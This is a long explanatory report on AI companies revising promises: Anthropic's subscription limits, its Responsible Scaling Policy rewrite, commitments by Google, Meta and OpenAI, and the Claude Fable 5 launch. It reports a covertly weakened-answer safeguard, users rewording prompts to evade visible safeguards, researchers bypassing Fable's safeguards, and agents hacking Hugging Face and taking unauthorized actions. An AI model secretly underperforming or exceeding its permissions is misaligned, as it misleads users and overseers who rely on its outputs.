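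Anthropic's terms of February 2024 already banned access "through automated or non-human means, whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", unless the customer used an API key or had explicit permission. OpenCode's users had no right to this access and had been relying on weak enforcement. But many of them were paying customers who may never have read the clause, and Anthropic had let them build their work around the tool. It could have given them a few weeks' warning before enforcing the rule.

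### What an all-day agent costs

The price of a subscription assumes that a person has to sleep. As an example, take an agent that sends one request a minute, day and night. Each request reads 50,000 tokens of code and instructions and writes 500 tokens. At the API price of Claude Opus 5.5 ($4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written), one request costs:

50,000 × $4 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.20 to read

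500 × $20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.01 to write

At 1,440 requests a day, the agent would cost $302.40 a day, or $9,072 over 30 days. This estimate is probably too high, because an agent rereads much of the same text and API customers pay less for repeated text. If a 90% discount applied to everything it read, each request would cost $0.03 and the 30-day total would be $1,296.

Anthropic's most expensive Max plan cost $200 a month. Even with the discount, the agent's monthly usage would cost about six and a half times that at API prices. Someone who sent 100 requests of the same size each day would use $90 worth a month. At $0.03 a request, the $200 fee covers about 222 requests a day. Few people would type more than that, but an agent would exceed it in less than four hours.

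The API price includes a profit margin, so the gap between $200 and $1,296 is not Anthropic's loss. Subscriptions also have usage limits, which would stop some agents before the end of the month. The same gap exists for heavy users of Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. A Hacker News user quoted by VentureBeat said that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens. The gap explains why Anthropic wanted to limit automated use, but it does not fully explain why the company singled out other companies' tools. A cap on tokens would protect its computers equally well whichever program sent the requests. Blocking other companies' tools also steered customers towards Claude Code, where Anthropic controls both the speed of use and the product.

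### OpenClaw and the changes that followed

OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs AI agents continuously and lets them act across a person's apps. On 3 April 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw or similar tools. Users could still connect them to Claude, but would have to pay through the API or a pay-as-you-go option called extra usage. "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools," he wrote, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*. He said Anthropic had limited capacity and was giving priority to customers of its own products and API.

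The shortage was probably real. Anthropic had already tightened its five-hour session limits at peak times, and heavy use by agents can make Claude less available to everyone else. Anthropic therefore had a better reason for the April change than for the January one, for which it had mainly cited bugs. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said he had pressed Anthropic to reconsider, though he had an interest in the matter because OpenAI had hired him.

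The rules changed several more times during the year:

| Date (2026) | What Anthropic did | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Blocked subscription logins in OpenCode and similar tools | None |
| 3 April | Stopped subscriptions from powering OpenClaw | Announced late on a Friday, in force that weekend |
| Mid-May | Announced a separate monthly credit for outside tools and automated use, from 15 June | About a month |
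| 15 June | Paused the plan on the day it was due to start | – |
| 7 October | Added monthly API credits to the Max, Ultra and Team plans | – |

Anthropic softened the April change with a one-time credit. According to Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026), Pro subscribers could claim $20, and Max subscribers $100 or $200 depending on plan. They had to switch on extra usage, claim the credit by 17 April and spend it within 90 days. Anthropic presented the credit as a celebration of new prepaid bundles rather than as compensation, but subscribers could spend it on outside tools. Even $200 would have paid for less than five days of the agent in the example. Anthropic's terms make most payments non-refundable, so a subscriber who wanted Claude only for OpenClaw generally had no contractual right to a refund for the rest of the month.

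The May plan divided subscribers because it restored access for some and reduced it for others. OpenClaw users would be able to use their subscriptions again, a change that VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* called a major reversal. But the new credit would replace the normal subscription limits for people who ran Anthropic's own software automatically or through another company's program. Zed, which makes a code editor, warned its users that they would get $20, $100 or $200 of credit a month, depending on their plan, and then pay API rates. Once the credit ran out, requests from users who had not enabled extra usage would fail until the next billing cycle, according to Digital Applied (2026).

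Anthropic had described the plan as bringing back support for outside tools. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that some people who replied to the company's product manager accused it of "gaslighting" and said they were moving to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both descriptions were accurate for different customers, which suggests Anthropic should have explained the two effects separately.

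On 15 June, Anthropic paused its planned billing change for the Claude Agent SDK. *Anthropic hits pause on Claude Agent SDK billing change for now* suggests that the company may have met more resistance than it had expected. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) said that use through third-party apps would "still draw from your subscription limits".

The resulting rules are confusing. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page for developers still forbids them to offer a Claude login in their own products or to route requests through a customer's subscription, and the company may enforce this "without prior notice". Outside tools seem to be allowed if they run Anthropic's unmodified software and leave the sign-in to Anthropic, but not if they take over the customer's login, as OpenCode did. Subscribers can hardly be expected to know which method a tool uses.

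Anthropic never promised that subscriptions would work with outside tools, so neither block broke a promise. It came closest after the January block, when it updated its documentation to ban the use of subscription logins "in any other product, tool, or service" and then, after an outcry, said that nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*. That statement did not commit Anthropic to anything in the future, but an OpenClaw user might well have been reassured by it before losing access in April. The developers therefore have a stronger complaint about notice than about the rule itself. The coding company Windsurf had raised a similar complaint in June 2025, when it said that Anthropic had given it less than a week's notice before cutting off most of its access to Claude.

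### How OpenAI and Google responded

OpenAI welcomed outside coding tools that Anthropic had blocked. After the January block, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, said he was working with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans inside OpenCode. OpenCode also kept offering Claude through its own $200-a-month service, which reportedly used the paid API. In May, as Anthropic's customers complained about the credit plan, Altman offered new business customers two months of free Codex use.

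Google introduced a similar restriction within days of Anthropic, according to Garry's List. The site strongly opposed both companies' decisions and compared them to the music industry's treatment of its customers.

OpenAI's generosity is weak evidence that it respected developers more. It was trying to win customers from a rival, and Anthropic had more need to ration its computing power because the programmers who used agents most heavily preferred it. Axios expected every company to move away from unlimited use eventually, since all of them face the same costs. OpenAI did openly permit OpenCode's users to use their subscriptions in the tool, which Anthropic had never done. If OpenAI later withdraws that permission, the amount of warning it gives will show whether it learned from Anthropic's mistakes.

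## Promises on safety and openness that companies changed

When an AI company changes a promise about safety, cancelling a subscription often doesn't protect the people who relied on it, because a dangerous model could harm people who have never used it. AI companies have made such promises in policies, blog posts and agreements with governments, usually without legal force, and have since changed or neglected several of them. The best-documented case is Anthropic's promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

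### Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy covered catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act autonomously. Each higher level required better protection against theft of the model's weights and stricter controls on its use.

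Anthropic said it would test for the next level every three months, and whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. If a model came close to the next level before the matching protections were ready, the company would stop training. It committed, in bold type on the second page, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" in that situation. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

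The 2023 text gave Anthropic little room to use competitors as an excuse. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' language models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Ordinary commercial competition would not have allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially. That required an "extreme emergency", for example a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

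The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The table compares three versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*: the first, the last before the rewrite (2025), and the rewrite itself (2026).

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | Use equally strong interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of models at least as capable | Explain in a public report whether the benefits justify the risks |
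| What competitors' behaviour changes | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a dangerous threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Anthropic must delay only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards |

Anthropic put the May 2025 exception in a footnote near the end of the policy. If it used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. In the main text, Anthropic still promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

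### The February 2026 revision

The third version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic kept its existing protections. However, the old policy would have required security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves for more capable models, and the new one only recommends it.

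Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, or if every competitor that had one or was about to have one could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risks. For AI research, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it said were not "hard commitments".

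Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It also said that the US government had been slow to act on safety, and that the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

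Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more candid in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from states by then without a pause that might last years, or restrictions with a similar effect. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

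This is a good argument against the old rule, because punishing a company for finding danger gives it a reason not to find any. It is also an uncomfortable admission, because the policy was supposed to make Anthropic more careful as its models became more dangerous, and the person in charge of revising it says it created pressure to be less careful.

The timing made some people suspicious. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it had determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under the old policy, if a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic had to show that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. The new policy dropped the threshold and the requirement. However, Karnofsky had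 been arguing for the change for about a year, and Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it was not simply avoiding the subject.

### Whether a pause by one company achieves anything

Anthropic's central defence is that the risk depends on what every developer does. If one stops while the others continue, it argues, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

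One reply is that a costly pause would get the world's attention. Williams and Freund thought it would be a credible signal that could prompt collective action, whereas a report in which a company acknowledged high risk but defended a release would not. Karnofsky answered that a pause would alert people only if the evidence of danger was convincing. While the evidence is ambiguous, he expected most people to see a pause as a false alarm. He also thought some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

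This defence is stronger when the pause is longer and the company's lead is smaller. A company six months ahead could stop for a month and stay ahead, but a pause of several years would probably leave it too far behind to compete. The old policy could have required either. Anthropic's argument is strong against an open-ended pause but much weaker against a short one, so it could have kept a promise to pause for a limited time.

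In the summer of 2026, after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the isolated systems in which its models run. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. These limited pauses show that a company can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals, but they are little evidence of whether it would accept a long and costly halt.

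Williams and Freund raised a different objection. If only collective action can keep the risk low, as Anthropic argued, then the company should campaign harder for strong regulation. Its donations to Public First are some evidence that it was doing so, although the policies it backed were mainly about transparency rather than compulsory pauses. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own.

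### Broken promise or permitted revision

The policy always allowed amendments. The board had to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic's public-benefit mission, and Anthropic had to publish them by the day they took effect. Anthropic appears to have followed this procedure, so in a narrow sense it revised the promise under its own terms. It also changed the rule before it had openly faced a choice, with any model, between pausing and breaking its promise.

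But the 2023 version also said that Anthropic expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a new safety level. Dropping the general commitment to pause was a much bigger change. Karnofsky described the old commitments as "implied", and Anthropic's 2023 announcement did say that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's submission to the British government, used almost the same words. But the policy itself was more direct and included "We commit to pause training" in its list of initial commitments, so people who remember a firm promise are right about the 2023 text. The promise was weaker by late 2024, though only people who read the exception would have known.

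Anthropic's employees also encouraged the stronger reading. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote in the comments on Karnofsky's post that they had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger now says he meant only that the text stated where the limits were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair reading of his words, but a limit commits the company to little if the company can move it when it becomes inconvenient.

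Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), accepted that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the rule later. He still called the change a broken promise, because people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to support Anthropic. Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held accountable for having made the promise. Their complaint therefore holds even if Karnofsky is right about pauses. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the policy. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

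Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". The company benefited from that impression and did little to correct it, so the revision counts against its integrity even though the company's procedure allowed it.

Anthropic missed the deadline it announced in 2023 for writing its ASL-4 safeguards. The announcement said "our commitment is to write them before we reach ASL-3". A later version of the policy relaxed the deadline, requiring Anthropic to specify safeguards only before a model reached the relevant threshold. In May 2025, the company activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that they were necessary. That month's version of the policy still left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update", and in February 2026 Anthropic described the higher levels as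 "largely undefined".

Mowshowitz also accused Anthropic of abandoning an earlier promise not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Several people say employees told them about the promise in private, but Habryka acknowledged that outsiders can't check most of the evidence. It may have been an intention that came to sound more like a promise as people repeated it. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use, and concluded that a stand a company takes today is better evidence than a promise about what it will do later.

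### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess severe risks and to tell the public how they did so, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to its benefit. Google had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models, including its safety tests.

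Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without such a report. In mid-April it published a short model card, a summary of a model's abilities and testing, and it added detail later. Google said the March release was experimental. In August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to set a timetable for publishing safety evaluations.

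Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks, including by the UK government's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. This did not address the complaint about disclosure, since testing a model does not tell the public what the tests found.

The parliamentarians overstated their case if they meant that Google broke the literal terms of the Seoul text, which set no deadline for reporting on an individual model. The White House commitment was more specific about reports but didn't set a deadline either. Even so, a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model, and calling a release "experimental" doesn't make it safer for its users. By publishing its report late, Google followed the wording of its promise more closely than the purpose.

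### Meta's move towards closed models

In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay accompanying the release of the Llama 3.1 models for download. He wrote that Meta was committed to open-source AI. He argued that developers needed models they could control and adapt without depending on a single supplier, and that wide scrutiny would make open models safer. He also said that giving models away would not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to them was not its business.

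A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, as a closed model, but said it hoped to open later versions.

In an April 2024 interview, Zuckerberg had said that Meta would not release a model openly if a major change in its abilities made that irresponsible. His essay argued strongly for open releases as a strategy and expressed a general commitment to them, but it did not promise to release every future model. Developers could reasonably expect more open models from Meta, and those who planned their products around that expectation have reason to be disappointed, but not to accuse Meta of breaking a promise.

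His 2024 argument about business incentives has held up less well than his reservation about safety. A company that releases models openly because it does not sell access to them has less reason to stay open if selling access becomes important to its business. Safety may have been a real reason for the change, but the commercial reason for openness had also weakened. Developers can at least keep using the models they have already downloaded.

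### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI's post *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years, a specific figure that should have made the promise easier to check.

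OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date" in July 2023, which is considerably less than the fifth of all its computing power that people often remember. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by then and 400 units two years later, the promise would still cover only 20 units, or 5% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't specify how it would spread the computing over the four years, so providing little in the first year would not prove a breach.

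Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips and that the team never came close to receiving the promised fifth of computing power. OpenAI moved some of the researchers to other groups and said that safety work would continue across the company.

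OpenAI could have kept the promise by giving the same computing power to those groups, but it published no figures showing that it had. On the available evidence, this is the clearest broken promise among the four companies. The commitment was specific and had no stated exception, and OpenAI closed the team meant to receive the computing power with more than three years of the commitment left.

### Scorecards of company commitments

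Individual cases can mislead, because critics choose the ones that look worst. Some researchers have instead applied the same criteria to many companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments that companies made in 2023 into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

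A score of zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which is different from evidence of a breach. A company might protect its weights well but say little about how, because describing its defences could help a thief. The method is fairer for promises about openness, because a company that promised to publish something and has not published it has broken its promise.

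OpenAI ranked first despite its treatment of the team that Sutskever and Leike led. The scorecard covered only the White House commitments, which did not include the computing pledge. A company can therefore score well and still break a promise it made elsewhere.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, in which outside experts grade companies' safety practices using public information and answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that could threaten human survival. The grades depend on the experts' views of good practice, so a company can get a low grade without breaking a promise.

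*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. This suggests that weak promises are as much of a problem as broken ones, and that rating companies only on whether they kept their promises would favour those that promised very little.

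All three assessments came before Anthropic's revision. Such a change is hard to score on any scorecard because a company that lowers its own standard may find it easier to comply. Comparing successive versions of a policy, as Williams and Freund did, reveals the lower standard, but checking a company against its current policy does not.

### Apology, denial and the repair of trust

Once people think a company has let them down, its response can affect whether they trust it again. Kim and colleagues tested this in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004). Participants watched a recorded interview with an applicant for an accounting job who was accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. Some learned that the alleged cause was poor knowledge of the tax rules, a failure of competence, and others that the alleged error was deliberate, a failure of integrity. The applicant then either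 apologised and accepted responsibility or denied the accusation.

An apology restored trust better than a denial when the accusation was about competence, but a denial worked better when it was about integrity. The researchers attribute this to people interpreting the two kinds of failure differently. A good accountant can make a mistake, so admitting one and promising to learn from it is reassuring. But people assume that an honest accountant would not cheat even once, so admitting to cheating damages trust more than expressing regret repairs it.

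In a second experiment, participants also received evidence about whether the applicant was guilty. Trust recovered better when a guilty applicant had apologised and when an innocent one had denied the charge. Besides being dishonest, denying a changed promise is therefore a poor strategy for a company when people can still read the original.

Anthropic mostly responded to criticism of its scaling policy by treating the problem as one of competence. Karnofsky wrote about "design flaws" and learning from them. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, said it had ["misjudged what the environment would look like at this point"]. These statements were close to apologies for a bad forecast. On integrity, Anthropic's defenders came closer to denying any fault, pointing out that the policy had always allowed revisions.

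Going by Kim and colleagues' results, this should work with people who accept that the old policy was an honest mistake and fail with those who think Anthropic knowingly let others rely on a promise it might not keep. The reactions fit that prediction. Williams and Freund, who largely accepted the company's reasoning, became more positive after studying the new policy. Habryka and Mowshowitz, who thought the issue was whether Anthropic kept its word, agreed that the old policy had been a mistake but still trusted the company's commitments less.

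The fit is suggestive at most, since these are a few well-informed people who already had views about Anthropic, while the experiments measured reactions to a stranger within a single session. Unlike the job applicant, a company can also regain trust by keeping its next promises where outsiders can check. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported meeting two of the goals in its new safety roadmap and had given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Anthropic chose those goals partly because they were achievable, so meeting them is modest evidence of integrity. It would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic delayed a profitable model in response to an outside review that criticised the company.

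## Claude Fable 5: hidden limits and a sudden withdrawal

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public. The company had set it to give weaker answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user. Researchers objected, and by the next evening Anthropic had dropped the secrecy but kept the restriction. On Friday the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone for about 19 days.

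### What Anthropic disclosed at launch

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to approved organisations because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable, the version for everyone else, came with classifiers that detected requests on risky subjects and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

In its launch post, Anthropic listed three such subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs" and estimated that it would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. The post did not mention a fourth restriction, on help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page document about the model's tests and safeguards, describes that restriction on page 13.

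Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the original. It stated that the fourth safeguard "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective through methods such as these:

- Prompt modification changes the user's request before the model processes it.
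- Steering vectors are numbers that the company adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of parameters to change the model's behaviour without retraining all of it.

The measure targeted work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model across many computers. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original text in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The effect on those few customers could still be large. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the limit would apply to 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they sent 1% of the traffic, it would apply to 3%.

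Anthropic published the policy but concealed each use of it. The company deserves credit for writing the policy down, which is how outsiders found out about it. But anyone who read only the launch post could reasonably have concluded that Fable always told users when a safeguard had affected an answer.

### The change of course

Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that it came from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic as well as from its regular critics. Lambert called the measure "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic announced late on Wednesday that it would make the limit visible, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company apologised and said it had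 made "the wrong tradeoff".

| Subject of the request | At launch | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Opus 4.8 answers and the user is told | Same |
| Developing frontier language models | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer and the user is not told | Opus 4.8 answers and the user is told |

The table describes Anthropic's own apps. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason and can choose to have Opus answer instead.

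*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained its original decision. People who want to evade a visible safeguard can see when they have failed and reword the request until the warning stops appearing. To resist this, the company has to make the safeguard broader, which catches more innocent requests. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and quicker to build. This is a real disadvantage of openness, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms after the change.

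Fable's filters already tended to flag harmless questions. On the Wednesday, Understanding AI's writer asked it "What is protein?" and got an answer from Opus instead. Anthropic had started with a very broad biology filter to release the model sooner, and it narrowed the filter later in the summer.

### The safety case for the limit

Anthropic's argument begins with AI models' ability to speed up AI research. In the system card, the company wrote that it worried about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" that might lack comparable safeguards, although it was uncertain how severe the risk was. Its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but a technical limit also restrains developers willing to break those terms, who may be the least careful.

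The limit would also protect Anthropic from competition. Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. He thought the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew. Ball wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

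Howard's objection is strong because holding rivals back reduces the danger only if the leading company is more careful than they are. Under its February scaling policy, Anthropic must delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, so a wider lead could in principle make it more cautious. But the June measure did not commit Anthropic to using any extra time to be more cautious.

The system card also offered little evidence that Fable would greatly accelerate a rival. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. A smaller gain might still matter to a competitor a few months behind. The limit is therefore consistent with these findings as a precaution, but they do not prove there was a threat.

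### Why concealment caused more anger than the limit

Lambert accepted that Anthropic could restrict its own product. His strongest objection was to a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me". He expected the visible filters to frustrate users, but thought the company was "intellectually consistent" in using them, and asked why it had not built a visible filter for AI research. Anthropic did roughly that the next day.

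A hidden limit can do users much more harm than a refusal, which sets them back little more than the time it takes to try another tool. Suppose a researcher asks Fable for software that spreads training over many chips, and the code it produces runs slowly. She might spend a week looking for a flaw in her own design. If she is testing Fable for a published comparison, she may report a score below what the model can achieve, and her readers will have no way of knowing.

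The hidden limit also creates doubt among users it never affects. Anthropic estimated that the limit affected only 0.03% of traffic, or 3 requests in 10,000. If Fable also gives poor answers to 2% of ordinary requests, about 200 answers in 10,000 will be poor for reasons unrelated to the limit. A user who blames a poor answer on sabotage will therefore be wrong almost 99% of the time, but has no way to find out. Anthropic's estimate could not settle the matter, because users had to rely on the company that was hiding the limit. Some were already suspicious, as Goldman noted that developers had complained earlier in the year about quiet changes that made Claude Code worse.

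In Mayer and colleagues' model, an open restriction mostly affects how capable customers think the product is, whereas a hidden one makes them doubt the company's integrity. This helps explain why the hidden measure, which affected so few requests, drew more anger than the biology filter, which affected far more.

Some critics objected to the limit itself. Willison was pleased that Anthropic had made it visible but thought the company should drop it entirely. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. Lambert praised the quick reversal but said it "does not fully address the trust that has been broken".

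### The 30-day retention rule

Fable 5's other unwelcome condition was a data retention rule. From 9 June, Anthropic required prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days for all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including use through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. This mainly affected businesses with confidential data, many of which had arranged for the provider to store neither prompts nor answers, known as zero data retention. Individual subscribers and organisations on standard terms saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their data.

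Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Someone trying to get past a safeguard may send hundreds of slight variations of the same prompt, each of which looks harmless by itself. A spying or extortion campaign may also consist of many ordinary-looking tasks. Anthropic said it would not train models on the retained data, would let only a few approved reviewers read any of it, and would log each time they did.

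Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) objected that the rule overrode agreements companies had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. Companies could keep zero retention for existing uses by staying with Opus 4.8, but had to give it up to use the best model. Forrester also noted that the rule came soon after a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and suggested that "potential government visibility" was now a related concern. But the framework Forrester described was voluntary and covered access to models, not to customers' prompts.

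The day after the launch, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* said that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years, and that Microsoft feared exposing customer data and corporate details to a rival. Microsoft still offered the model to its own customers as an optional preview, with a warning that the model's provider would control the stored data.

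Anthropic acknowledged within days that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". In August, OpenAI began testing a system that it said could detect misuse across related requests without retaining customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic dropped its rule in September, after less than three months. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributed the change to pressure from businesses. Large customers won their concession much more slowly than the researchers who had objected to the hidden limit.

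### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

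The administration cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could get past Fable's safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of those safeguards and obtained information about software vulnerabilities. A White House official later told Axios that the administration "never wanted this to happen" but had no choice.

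Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the weakness was narrow, gave access only to routine defensive work, and revealed nothing that other public models could not find. It argued that companies could hardly release new models if governments recalled them for flaws of this kind. It also pointed out that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

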